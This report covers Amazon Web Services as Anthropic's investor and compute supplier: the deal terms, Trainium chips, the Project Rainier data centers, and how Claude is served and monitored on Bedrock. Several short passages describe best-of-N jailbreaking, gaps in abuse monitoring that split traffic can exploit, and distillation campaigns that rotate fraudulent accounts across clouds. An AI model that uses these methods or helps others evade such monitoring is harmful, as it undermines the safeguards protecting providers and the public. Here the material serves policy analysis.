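# Amazon Web Services: Compute Partner to Anthropic and Subject of AI Policy

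## What AWS is, and how its investment in Anthropic works

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud division and the largest cloud provider in the world. It owns data centers and rents out the servers, storage and networks inside them, on which customers run software they choose. This basic product is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). AWS also sells finished services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon itself and others. Liverance (2026), in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion*, says $11 billion a year is 6 percent of AWS's current annual sales, which implies sales of about $180 billion. Customers have also signed for about $578 billion of services that AWS has yet to deliver, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

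Anthropic, based in San Francisco, develops the Claude family of AI models. It needs a cloud provider mainly for compute, the processing power that specialized chips in data centers supply. Training uses compute to set a model's weights, its internal numbers, from data. Whoever copies the weights has the model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, so its cost grows with every new customer.

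Renting from AWS gets a lab computing capacity sooner than building its own data centers, because AWS already has sites and power. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its annualized revenue had grown from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion, and that the growth was straining its infrastructure and hurting reliability at peak hours. A large data center usually takes longer than those few months to build. Renting also spares the lab from paying for buildings up front. But the lab then keeps its weights on another company's machines and depends on those machines to serve its users, and in this case the owner, Amazon, is also a large shareholder in the lab.

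### What Amazon has put in

Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic so far. It lent $8 billion through convertible notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025, then bought $5 billion of nonvoting stock in each of the Series G and Series H funding rounds, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), which draws on Amazon's quarterly report. The Series G purchase came with a wider agreement in April 2026, when Amazon also offered up to $20 billion more. Series H used $5 billion of that, so $15 billion is still available.

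A convertible note is a loan that the lender can either have repaid on the due date or exchange for shares on terms set in the contract. Amazon's notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). A $1,000 loan at the lower conversion price becomes about 478 shares, worth about $39,700 at the $83 share price of Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. At the higher conversion price, it becomes 198 shares, worth about $16,400. If Anthropic had failed, Amazon would have had a creditor's claim on any remaining assets, ahead of the shareholders.

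Amazon had already converted some notes into preferred stock before the IPO. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the remaining notes had $6.2 billion of principal and could convert into 1.84 billion shares, at an average of about $3.37 each. Only about 293 million of those shares were issued at the IPO, because the contract stops Amazon from converting notes once its stake reaches 12 percent, and Amazon chose not to waive that cap. The notes left over were rolled into new ones, which convert at the end of any quarter when there is room under the cap, or come due in cash. It is not obvious why Amazon declined to convert more notes at such a low price. It may have wanted to avoid the extra attention that a bigger holding draws from accountants and competition authorities, but this is a guess.

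Amazon also invested cheaply in April, at a valuation of $350 billion when other investors were offering more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, examined the contracts and found that Amazon's further money, the $20 billion facility, becomes available only when milestones are met. The milestones depend on units of computing capacity, the numbers for which Anthropic redacted, so the investment and the cloud contract are hard to treat as separate deals.

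Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion at the IPO price, and its unconverted notes would add roughly $128 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Between January and September 2026, Amazon reported $62.9 billion in gains on its holdings in private companies, mostly from Anthropic. Amazon has said it is holding its shares, so none of this is cash yet.

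### What Anthropic owes in return

Under the April 2026 agreement, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with AWS between May 2026 and April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay the difference. It cannot cancel unless Amazon materially breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

If the minimum is spread evenly, it comes to $11 billion a year, or $2.75 billion a quarter, though it could well rise over time as Amazon delivers more capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, $2.75 billion would have been about 16 percent of Anthropic's $17.0 billion in revenue and a bit over a quarter of the $9.9 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports $895.4 billion in total commitments from the amended IPO filing, and the full AWS minimum is about 12 percent of that. At $11 billion a year, Amazon's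 whole $18 billion would pay Anthropic's AWS bill for about twenty months.

Google and Microsoft have the same kind of contract. The figures below come from Sean, except Microsoft's minimum, which Cape Fear Advisors took from the final prospectus. That minimum had been $44.9 billion in the November 2 filing.

| Provider | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
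| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $7.1 billion |

Anthropic has promised more money to Google than to AWS, and over a shorter period, although its April announcement called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". The minimum it owes Google excludes a further order of Google's chips for 2028 to 2031, which Sean reports at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026) also found more of the committed money going to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon or Microsoft.

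The word "primary" can still be accurate in another sense. Anthropic was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in April, and it may well do its most important training on AWS, or more of its training there than anywhere else. Anthropic can also spend more than the minimums. But it would be wrong to take "primary" to mean that most of Anthropic's future compute will come from Amazon.

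### Shares without votes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. They opened at $111.50 and fell to around $95 by the afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Alongside the IPO, seven of Anthropic's suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but not Amazon, bought $26 billion of nonvoting stock at the offer price.

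The size of Amazon's stake depends on which document one reads. The amended filing of November 17 projected 14.7 percent, or 23.8 percent if all the notes converted. Anthropic then sold more shares than planned, and the final prospectus gave 14.6 and 23.6 percent. When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the banks had also taken up their option on another 147 million shares. Dividing Amazon's 1.94 billion shares by the larger total gives about 14.5 percent, and about 23.4 percent with every note converted. (These figures sit above the 12 percent cap, presumably because the cap works from a wider count that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.)

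None of it carries an ordinary vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several classes of stock, and four of them matter here:

- Class A, which the public buys, has one vote a share.
- Class N, which Amazon holds, has the same claim on the company's value and no vote except where the law requires one.
- Class F is a single share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters.
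- Class T lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elect a majority of the board.

Even with full voting rights, Amazon could not outvote the founders or choose most of the directors. Class N stock generally converts to Class A when its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer, so Amazon's shares can gain votes only if Amazon sells them.

### What the competition authorities decided

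Britain's Competition and Markets Authority was one of two authorities that looked at the partnership before the deals of 2026. It closed its review in September 2024 after concluding that it had no power to investigate the partnership as a merger. Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies did not meet the alternative test of a combined 25 percent share of supply. The authority therefore never ruled on whether the partnership harms competition, so people overstate the result when they call it a clearance, as they often do. Anthropic has grown so fast since then that the turnover ground would probably not hold today, though that is an inference.

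Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* in January 2025, after studying Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. They used the agency's power to demand information for research and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. They found that the cloud companies had secured equity and revenue-sharing rights, along with some rights to consultation, control or exclusivity, and that the labs had promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. They worried that other developers might lose access to compute and engineers, that the labs might find it costly to switch provider, and that the cloud companies might see sensitive technical and business information.

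The report is a good guide to how these deals began but less useful on their current scale, because Anthropic's spending promises have since grown far beyond what Amazon invested.

### Does dependence give Amazon influence anyway?

Lina Khan, who opened the FTC inquiry when she chaired the agency, told Axios in the week of the IPO that stakes like Amazon's create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, as Lichtenberg reports. Anthropic concedes much of this in its prospectus, where it describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and warns that they may put their own compute needs, or those of rival labs they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that Amazon will do this, though decent evidence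 that it could. Amazon also helps to sell Claude, and cloud marketplaces as a group bring in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

Anthropic's answer is to spread its work across a range of chips and suppliers, as the table above shows. Amazon's stake in Anthropic also restrains it. By Liverance's arithmetic, each dollar off Anthropic's share price costs Amazon about $1.9 billion, so withholding compute to win a dispute would be expensive for Amazon. But the stake deters Amazon only from actions that would lower Anthropic's share price, so it wouldn't stop Amazon from pressing Anthropic to grow faster or release sooner.

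In February 2026 Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, with $15 billion up front and $35 billion subject to conditions. OpenAI in turn agreed to add $100 billion over eight years to a $38 billion AWS contract from the previous November. Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic also combines an equity investment with a long cloud commitment, but the maximum investment is smaller. Amazon's investments in Anthropic would total $33 billion if it paid out the whole facility. Investing in both labs makes Amazon less dependent on either, which should strengthen its bargaining position with both when chips are scarce.

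In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told government officials that researchers had used Anthropic's model Fable 5 to obtain information for cyberattacks. The government then ordered Anthropic to shut down Fable and a second model, Mythos. Constantin (2026) gives this account in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, also traces the affair to a phone call from Jassy.

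If the reports are right, one call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, affected Anthropic more than most shareholders ever do by voting. The call had this effect because officials listened to Jassy, as they might have listened to the head of any company that size, and not because of Amazon's shares or its cloud contract. It also went against Amazon's short-term interest as an owner of Anthropic stock and a seller of Claude. The episode would support the dependence argument much better if Amazon had learned of the problem by hosting the models.

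### Do fixed payments make it costly to slow down?

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay for much of its compute whatever happens, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic says that to meet its commitments it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

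Kahn's concern is financial, but a small inference extends it to safety. Suppose Anthropic came to think that its next model was too dangerous to release, or that it should pause training. It would still have to pay AWS and the others, but without the revenue meant to cover those payments. This gives Anthropic a financial incentive to judge the model safe enough.

The AWS contract alone is modest next to Anthropic's revenue, so the main constraint is Anthropic's total commitments. Sean puts those falling due in the twelve months after September 2026 at $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic had about $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, and the IPO and the private placement have since added about $117 billion before fees. If Anthropic paused training, it would still earn revenue from its existing models and could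 use the idle training chips for inference or safety research. About $5 billion of its third-quarter compute was short-term, and Anthropic could presumably let that lapse first.

Competition is a rival explanation for any reluctance to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as ruling out a slowdown at the frontier unless the whole industry joins in. On that reading, competition is the main obstacle and would remain even if Anthropic owned every chip it used.

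Anthropic looks able to afford a pause of some months, so the contracts would be a poor excuse for refusing one. For a pause of several years, Anthropic would probably have to ask its providers for easier terms. Amazon might have good reason to grant them, because its shares in Anthropic were worth more at the IPO price than the entire $110 billion minimum.

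## Trainium chips and the Project Rainier data centers

Anthropic's compute at AWS comes mainly from Trainium, Amazon's own line of AI chips. Amazon's chip-design group, Annapurna Labs, develops the chips, and AWS installs them in its data centers and rents them out.

### From one chip to a cluster

A Trainium2 chip can do up to 1,299 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 667 trillion on more precise 16-bit numbers, according to AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture*. Real programs reach only part of these peak rates. The chip has 96 GiB of memory (about 103 billion bytes). Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between that memory and the processing cores, is 2.9 trillion bytes a second.

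One Trainium2 chip has too little memory for the largest models. Ergo, which Amazon released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, as Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*. At one byte each, those weights would fill eleven chips. AWS therefore groups 64 chips into an UltraServer, which consists of four 16-chip servers. Direct cables called NeuronLink let each chip exchange 1.28 trillion bytes a second with the others. The UltraServer has about 6 trillion bytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 185 trillion bytes a second, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers*.

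A separate network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), connects UltraServers within a building and between buildings. An UltraServer has 12.8 trillion bits a second of EFA capacity, which is 25 billion bytes a second for each of its 64 chips, or about a fiftieth of the NeuronLink rate. Engineers therefore try to keep constant data exchange between chips within one UltraServer and use EFA for less frequent traffic, such as combining the model updates that different groups of chips compute from different batches of training data.

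### Why memory bandwidth matters so much

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, running on a single Trainium2 for a single user:

- Fetching the weights takes 70 billion ÷ 2.9 trillion seconds, or about 24 milliseconds.
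- The arithmetic needs about two operations per weight, and 140 billion ÷ 1,299 trillion seconds is about 0.11 milliseconds.

The chip would produce about 41 tokens a second, and its processing cores would sit idle more than 99 percent of the time. Output would nearly double with twice the memory bandwidth but would hardly change with twice the processing speed.

Providers partly reduce this problem by serving many users at once, because one fetch of the weights can serve all of them. In this example, the arithmetic would take as long as the fetching at about 220 users. But the chip must also hold each conversation's context in memory and reread it for every token. If each context takes a billion bytes (an assumption, since the size varies a lot with the model and the length of the conversation), the chip has room for only 33 users. It then needs about 36 milliseconds to read everything and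 less than 4 for the arithmetic, so bandwidth is still the limit.

When a chip reads a prompt, it processes thousands of tokens in parallel for each fetch of the weights, so processing speed matters more than memory bandwidth. The same is true of most ordinary training. Reinforcement learning, however, combines training with inference. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training then adjusts the weights to favor what scored well. The model generates its attempts one token at a time, so a lab that relies heavily on reinforcement learning needs a lot of memory bandwidth even for training.

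### What Anthropic gains and gives up

Nvidia's H100, the usual point of comparison for AI chips, does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and Trainium2 does about 66 percent as many. Trainium2 has about 87 percent of the memory bandwidth that Nvidia specifies for the main server version of the H100, which is 3.35 trillion bytes a second. It also has more memory, with 103 billion bytes against the H100's 80 billion.

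Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 Instances Now Generally Available* (2024) reports that Trainium2 delivers 30 to 40 percent better performance per dollar than AWS's P5e and P5en servers, which use the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. This is Amazon's figure for its own product, and it depends on what AWS charges for both.

In *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) compared Trainium2 with Nvidia's newer GB200, which has nearly four times the 16-bit processing speed and 2.75 times the memory bandwidth. Counting the full cost of owning and running the hardware, they found that the GB200 still cost much less per unit of training compute, but that Trainium2 was highly competitive on cost per unit of memory bandwidth. They think this suited Anthropic because of its heavy use of reinforcement learning.

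According to Ontiveros and colleagues, Anthropic was heavily involved in designing Trainium2 and now takes part in all Trainium design decisions, making it the only AI lab besides Google DeepMind to work so closely with its chip designers. They expected Anthropic to use far more Trainium chips than Amazon itself does, which gives Amazon good reason to consider its requests. Annapurna's engineers presumably learn a fair amount about how Claude runs, since they need that knowledge to tune a chip for it.

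In return, Anthropic took a risk on what the same analysts called "a largely unproven chip". They also rated EFA behind competing networks in speed and ease of use. Programs tuned for Nvidia's chips have to be adapted to Neuron, AWS's software for Trainium, and Anthropic's engineers write some of the lowest-level code themselves. This work would not carry over if Anthropic moved to another supplier. Anthropic is only partly locked in, though, because it already runs Claude on Google's and Nvidia's chips.

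### Project Rainier

Amazon announced Project Rainier, a group of data centers filled with Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, in December 2024. It was in use by October 2025. The largest site is near New Carlisle, Indiana. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the project also has sites in Pennsylvania and Mississippi.

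The research group Epoch AI tracks New Carlisle building by building. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same 8-bit processing speed. The table gives the estimates from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. IT power is the power that the chips, servers and network equipment can draw, excluding cooling.

| Date | Buildings in operation | H100-equivalents | IT power |
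|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 300,000 | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | 11 | 471,000 | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | 16 | 686,000 | 910 MW |
| October 2026 | 18 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| March 2028 (projected) | 32 | 1,746,000 | 1,925 MW |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks New Carlisle as the largest AI data center it tracked in November 2026, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824.

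Sources disagree about how Anthropic uses the chips. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that three nearly finished AWS campuses existed solely to train Anthropic's models. Eight weeks later, Albergotti reported that most of the chips were being used for inference. Anthropic trained on some of them in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when customers needed more capacity. The later report is better evidence because it describes chips in use, while the earlier one was largely a forecast. The balance may well have changed since, but this schedule shows that Anthropic can easily switch the same chips between training and inference.

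### Two chip counts and two prices

Amazon said in October 2025 that Project Rainier had nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. In one part of the same announcement, it said Claude was "now on more than 1 million" Trainium2 chips, but in another it said it expected Claude to reach that number by the end of the year. Albergotti reported that a million chips were already running, all of them part of Rainier.

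These numbers probably describe different things. That month, AWS's chief executive said about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, which fits the seven buildings then in operation. The one million figure looks like the total across all sites, including chips due by December. Ron Diamant, Trainium's head architect, told Albergotti that Rainier could reach 1,300 exaflops, or 1,300 billion billion operations a second. Dividing that by the chip's 8-bit speed gives almost exactly one million chips, so he was evidently describing the full fleet.

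DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) uses the $11 billion that AWS announced for the Indiana campus in April 2024, early in the project. Epoch AI puts the cost of what stood there in October 2026 at $39.3 billion, including chips and servers. The general cost model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* allows $12 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and utilities and $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks. At New Carlisle's current size, the land, buildings and utilities alone would cost about $12.4 billion under that model. The $11 billion might leave out the chips or be an early budget that the project outgrew, but either way it is far too low as a price for the working site.

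### Working back from the estimates

Epoch AI's October 2026 figures for New Carlisle can be turned into chips, watts and dollars:

- **Chips.** 818,000 H100-equivalents × 1,979 trillion operations a second ÷ 1,299 trillion gives about 1.25 million Trainium2 chips.
- **Power per chip.** 1,037 megawatts ÷ 1.25 million is about 830 watts, including each chip's share of the servers and network.
- **Cost.** $39.3 billion ÷ 818,000 is about $48,000 per H100-equivalent, or about $31,500 per Trainium2 chip.

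The first result is probably a little high. The same calculation for the first 16 buildings gives about 1.05 million chips at 870 watts each. The two newest buildings add much more compute per megawatt, almost the same amount as the buildings planned for 2028, which Epoch AI assumes will use Trainium3. If the two newest buildings also use Trainium3, the site has about 1.05 million Trainium2 chips and 100,000 Trainium3 chips.

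None of this is an independent check on the site. SemiAnalysis gives about 500 watts for a Trainium2 chip alone, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the equipment when it lacks better data. That comes to 870 watts, so the division above only recovers Epoch AI's assumption. The cost is also just the power multiplied by $38 billion per gigawatt. Ontiveros and colleagues, whose firm also tracks chip production, expected just under a million Trainium2 chips at the largest campus, which is a better check.

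### How visible is a project like this?

Epoch AI starts from news reports and satellite images, which show when crews clear land, finish roofs and install generators. It then looks for the air-quality permits that data centers need for their diesel backup generators. The number and size of the generators give a rough idea of how much power the site is meant to use. At many sites Epoch AI can also count the fans on the cooling equipment and work out how much heat, and therefore power, the building handles.

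Counting fans does not work at New Carlisle because standard AWS buildings use outside air for cooling and have no obvious cooling equipment to count. Some dates are also estimates. Epoch AI listed buildings 17 and 18 as operational in October 2026 using a rule of thumb for how long AWS takes to bring a building online after finishing its roof, plus extra months for unfinished equipment. It estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time, which gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts for New Carlisle.

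Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the first campus to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, and that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't detail how to analyze the images. This makes it hard for others to settle such disagreements.

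Even so, outsiders can find a campus of this size, follow its growth and estimate its capacity well enough to tell a 1,000-megawatt site from a 100-megawatt one. They have much more trouble finding out who uses it. Epoch AI thinks two Amazon sites in Mississippi are likely part of Rainier, but marks Anthropic's use of them as speculative in both *Amazon Ridgeland* and *Amazon Madison Mega Site*. Satellite images also would not have shown the switch from inference by day to training by night. Verifying a limit on training runs would therefore require records from AWS or Anthropic.

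Epoch AI's database is also incomplete. In December 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Many smaller sites are missing, and together they could account for a lot of compute.

### Trainium3, Trainium4 and the 5-gigawatt agreement

The April 2026 agreement between Amazon and Anthropic covers up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, nearly five times New Carlisle's current capacity, and chips from Trainium2 through Trainium4. Anthropic expected to have nearly 1 gigawatt of that by the end of 2026. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, building all 5 gigawatts would cost about $190 billion, so Anthropic would probably have to spend well above the minimum in its AWS contract to use all of it. New Carlisle grew by only 127 megawatts between March and October, so most of the first gigawatt would have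 to come from other sites.

The next table compares the chips. AWS has stated its Trainium4 targets as multiples of Trainium3, so the last column converts them to absolute figures.

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 (targets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,299 trillion | 2,517 trillion | about 7,550 trillion |
| Memory | 96 GiB | 144 GiB | 288 GiB |
| Memory bandwidth, bytes per second | 2.9 trillion | 4.9 trillion | about 24.5 trillion |

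Trainium3 nearly doubles the 8-bit speed of Trainium2, but AWS lists almost the same 16-bit speed for both. According to AWS, the Trainium3 UltraServer holds up to 144 chips, and a switch connects every chip to every other. Xie and colleagues report that Trainium3 now beats Nvidia's GB300 in performance per dollar on InferenceX, an inference benchmark, which resolves some of the doubts raised in 2025.

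On December 1, 2026, AWS introduced Trainium3SR. To increase memory bandwidth, it pairs Trainium3 with a second chip that keeps its memory on the chip itself, where access is much faster. Trainium3 reads the prompt and the second chip generates the answer (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Ergo produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair. The higher number is a peak from an AWS demonstration, and so far customers can use the system only in a limited preview.

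In December 2025, AWS's targets for Trainium4 were at least six times Trainium3's speed on 4-bit numbers, three times its 8-bit speed and four times its memory bandwidth, according to Amazon. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a year later AWS raised the 4-bit target to ten times and the bandwidth target to five, saying that the chip was performing better than projected. AWS expects the first Trainium4 UltraServers to be in production in the second half of 2027 (Haranas, 2026). If the chip meets the bandwidth target, the 24-millisecond fetch in the example above would take about 3 milliseconds.

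AWS still plans to install 2 million more Nvidia chips over two years, and Nvidia has said that Trainium4 will support Nvidia's technology for linking chips.

Amazon plans to start selling Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027, according to Xie and colleagues. This may be a bigger change for oversight. So far AWS has rented out Trainium chips from its own data centers, so it has known which customer was renting each one. Once a buyer installs the chips elsewhere, AWS will know who bought them but not necessarily who is using them.

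## How Claude is offered through Amazon Bedrock

AWS also uses its chips to run Claude for its own customers, mainly through Amazon Bedrock. By April 2026, more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Bedrock, according to Anthropic, and Amazon said at the time that its Trainium chips handled most of Bedrock's inference. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Another count puts the share at about 44 percent, presumably for a different period. AWS is only one of these marketplaces, so its share must be smaller. OpenAI, in which Amazon also invests, now offers its models on Bedrock too.

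### From sign-up to answer

AWS has enabled Bedrock's models by default since October 2025, but Anthropic still requires customers to submit a one-time form before using Claude, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). The form asks for the company's name, website and industry, whether the users are inside or outside the company, and what they will use Claude for. The company gets access immediately after submitting the form, according to AWS's *Request access to models*. It accepts the license terms by using the model for the first time.

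AWS requires the form only for software that connects to Bedrock through bedrock-runtime, so customers can also avoid it by using the other entry point, bedrock-mantle. Fable 5.2, the newest and strongest Claude model on general sale, is available only through bedrock-runtime, so its users have to fill in the form.

With an older model such as Opus 4.8, the company can now send its contract, and Bedrock stores neither the prompt nor the answer. To use Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2, the company must first change a setting to let AWS keep its prompts and answers and have people review them, as AWS's *Data retention* explains. Otherwise, Bedrock refuses the request.

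The prompt then goes to servers that AWS runs. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that AWS keeps each model developer's models in a separate account that the developer cannot enter. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* says that Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that answer the request. AWS says its own staff cannot normally read the traffic either, with an exception for abuse detection.

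Under that exception, AWS keeps all Fable prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its software searches them for signs of misuse. If the software flags something, an AWS employee may read it. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS can ask a customer to explain suspicious use, and can suspend a customer that breaks the rules or fails to reply.

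### Why AWS reviews the prompts, not Anthropic

From its launch on June 9, 2026, Bedrock customers could use Fable 5 only if they let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. Many companies had chosen Bedrock because the model's developer never saw their data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes the security researcher Chris Farris, who thought the change turned Bedrock into "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

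The arrangement lasted three days, until AWS withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users on June 12. Anthropic had requested the withdrawal because of the government order that followed Andy Jassy's reported call. Both models have since returned to Bedrock. AWS now handles the review and says it does not share customers' content with Anthropic. The old sharing setting still exists but no longer has any effect.

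Anthropic wants the data kept because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. ("Covered Models" is Anthropic's name for models that it considers capable enough to need extra safeguards, currently the Fable and Mythos models.)

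The present arrangement has a gap because an attacker who divides the work between Bedrock, Google's cloud and Anthropic's own service leaves each company with only part of the evidence. AWS could warn the others about a suspicious account without sharing any prompts, and the value of its monitoring depends a good deal on whether it does.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an upcoming program that Anthropic developed with AWS and other cloud companies, will let eligible customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems will search the data, and any warnings will go to the customer, with no review by Anthropic's staff required. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that more than 100 customers, including large banks, helped design the program. On Bedrock, eligible customers can use Fable with no stored data until December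 31, 2026.

This should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's login, since the bank wants to catch the thief, but badly if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker would receive the warning. Anthropic therefore depends on choosing eligible customers carefully. The filters that check requests as they arrive still apply to everyone, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

### Claude Platform on AWS

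Since May 2026, AWS customers have also been able to buy Anthropic's own service, Claude Platform on AWS, through their AWS accounts. AWS handles login and billing, and Anthropic runs the model. The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* and the documents above.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model | AWS | Anthropic |
| Processes prompts and answers | AWS | Anthropic |
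| Keeps Fable prompts by default | AWS | Anthropic |
| Searches them for misuse | AWS | Anthropic |
| Sets usage limits | AWS | Anthropic |
| Sends the bill | AWS | AWS |

AWS (2026) announced that the service processes customer data outside the AWS security boundary. Anthropic operates the service, and AWS handles only billing and identity records. The data can still be in AWS's data centers, because Anthropic uses AWS infrastructure to process and store data for customer workspaces created since September 18, 2026. For older workspaces, it may use other providers.

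Anthropic releases new features on the platform sooner and can look for misuse there itself. It still recommends Bedrock to organizations, including many in regulated industries, that need AWS to be the only company processing their data.

### Who may use which model

In September 2025 Anthropic banned companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in places where it doesn't sell Claude, such as China. Anthropic was concerned that Chinese companies were reaching Claude through subsidiaries in other countries, as its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* notes that the ban could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

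AWS's form has no question about who owns the customer. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company could apparently fill it in truthfully and get access at once, even though Anthropic bans it. AWS may check ownership at another point, such as when a customer opens an account or signs a large contract, but none of the documented steps for getting Claude would catch this subsidiary. The evidence that AWS applies limits by country is slightly better. In *Bedrock Claude model access request failure*, a 2024 thread on AWS's support forum, a user who could not get Claude reported that AWS had confirmed a restriction on the account and said some models were available only in certain regions.

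AWS applies a much stricter check to Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable but with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic limits Mythos to approved partners, and Bedrock customers must pass verification before they can use it. According to AWS (2026), Mythos 5 was available at launch only to a small group that already had its predecessor. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and fixing security flaws, is also open only to eligible AWS customers.

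Bedrock can look up whether an account is on the short list approved for Mythos. Checking who owns a company is harder, because a company can hide its owners behind several layers of subsidiaries.

### Did the clouds help Chinese companies copy Claude?

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

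eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies listed cloud providers among the routes the companies used, along with the labs' own services and gray-market resellers. The companies also tried to switch routes automatically when one was blocked. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described a similar practice in February, in which resellers run large networks of fraudulent accounts and spread their traffic across Anthropic's service and third-party clouds.

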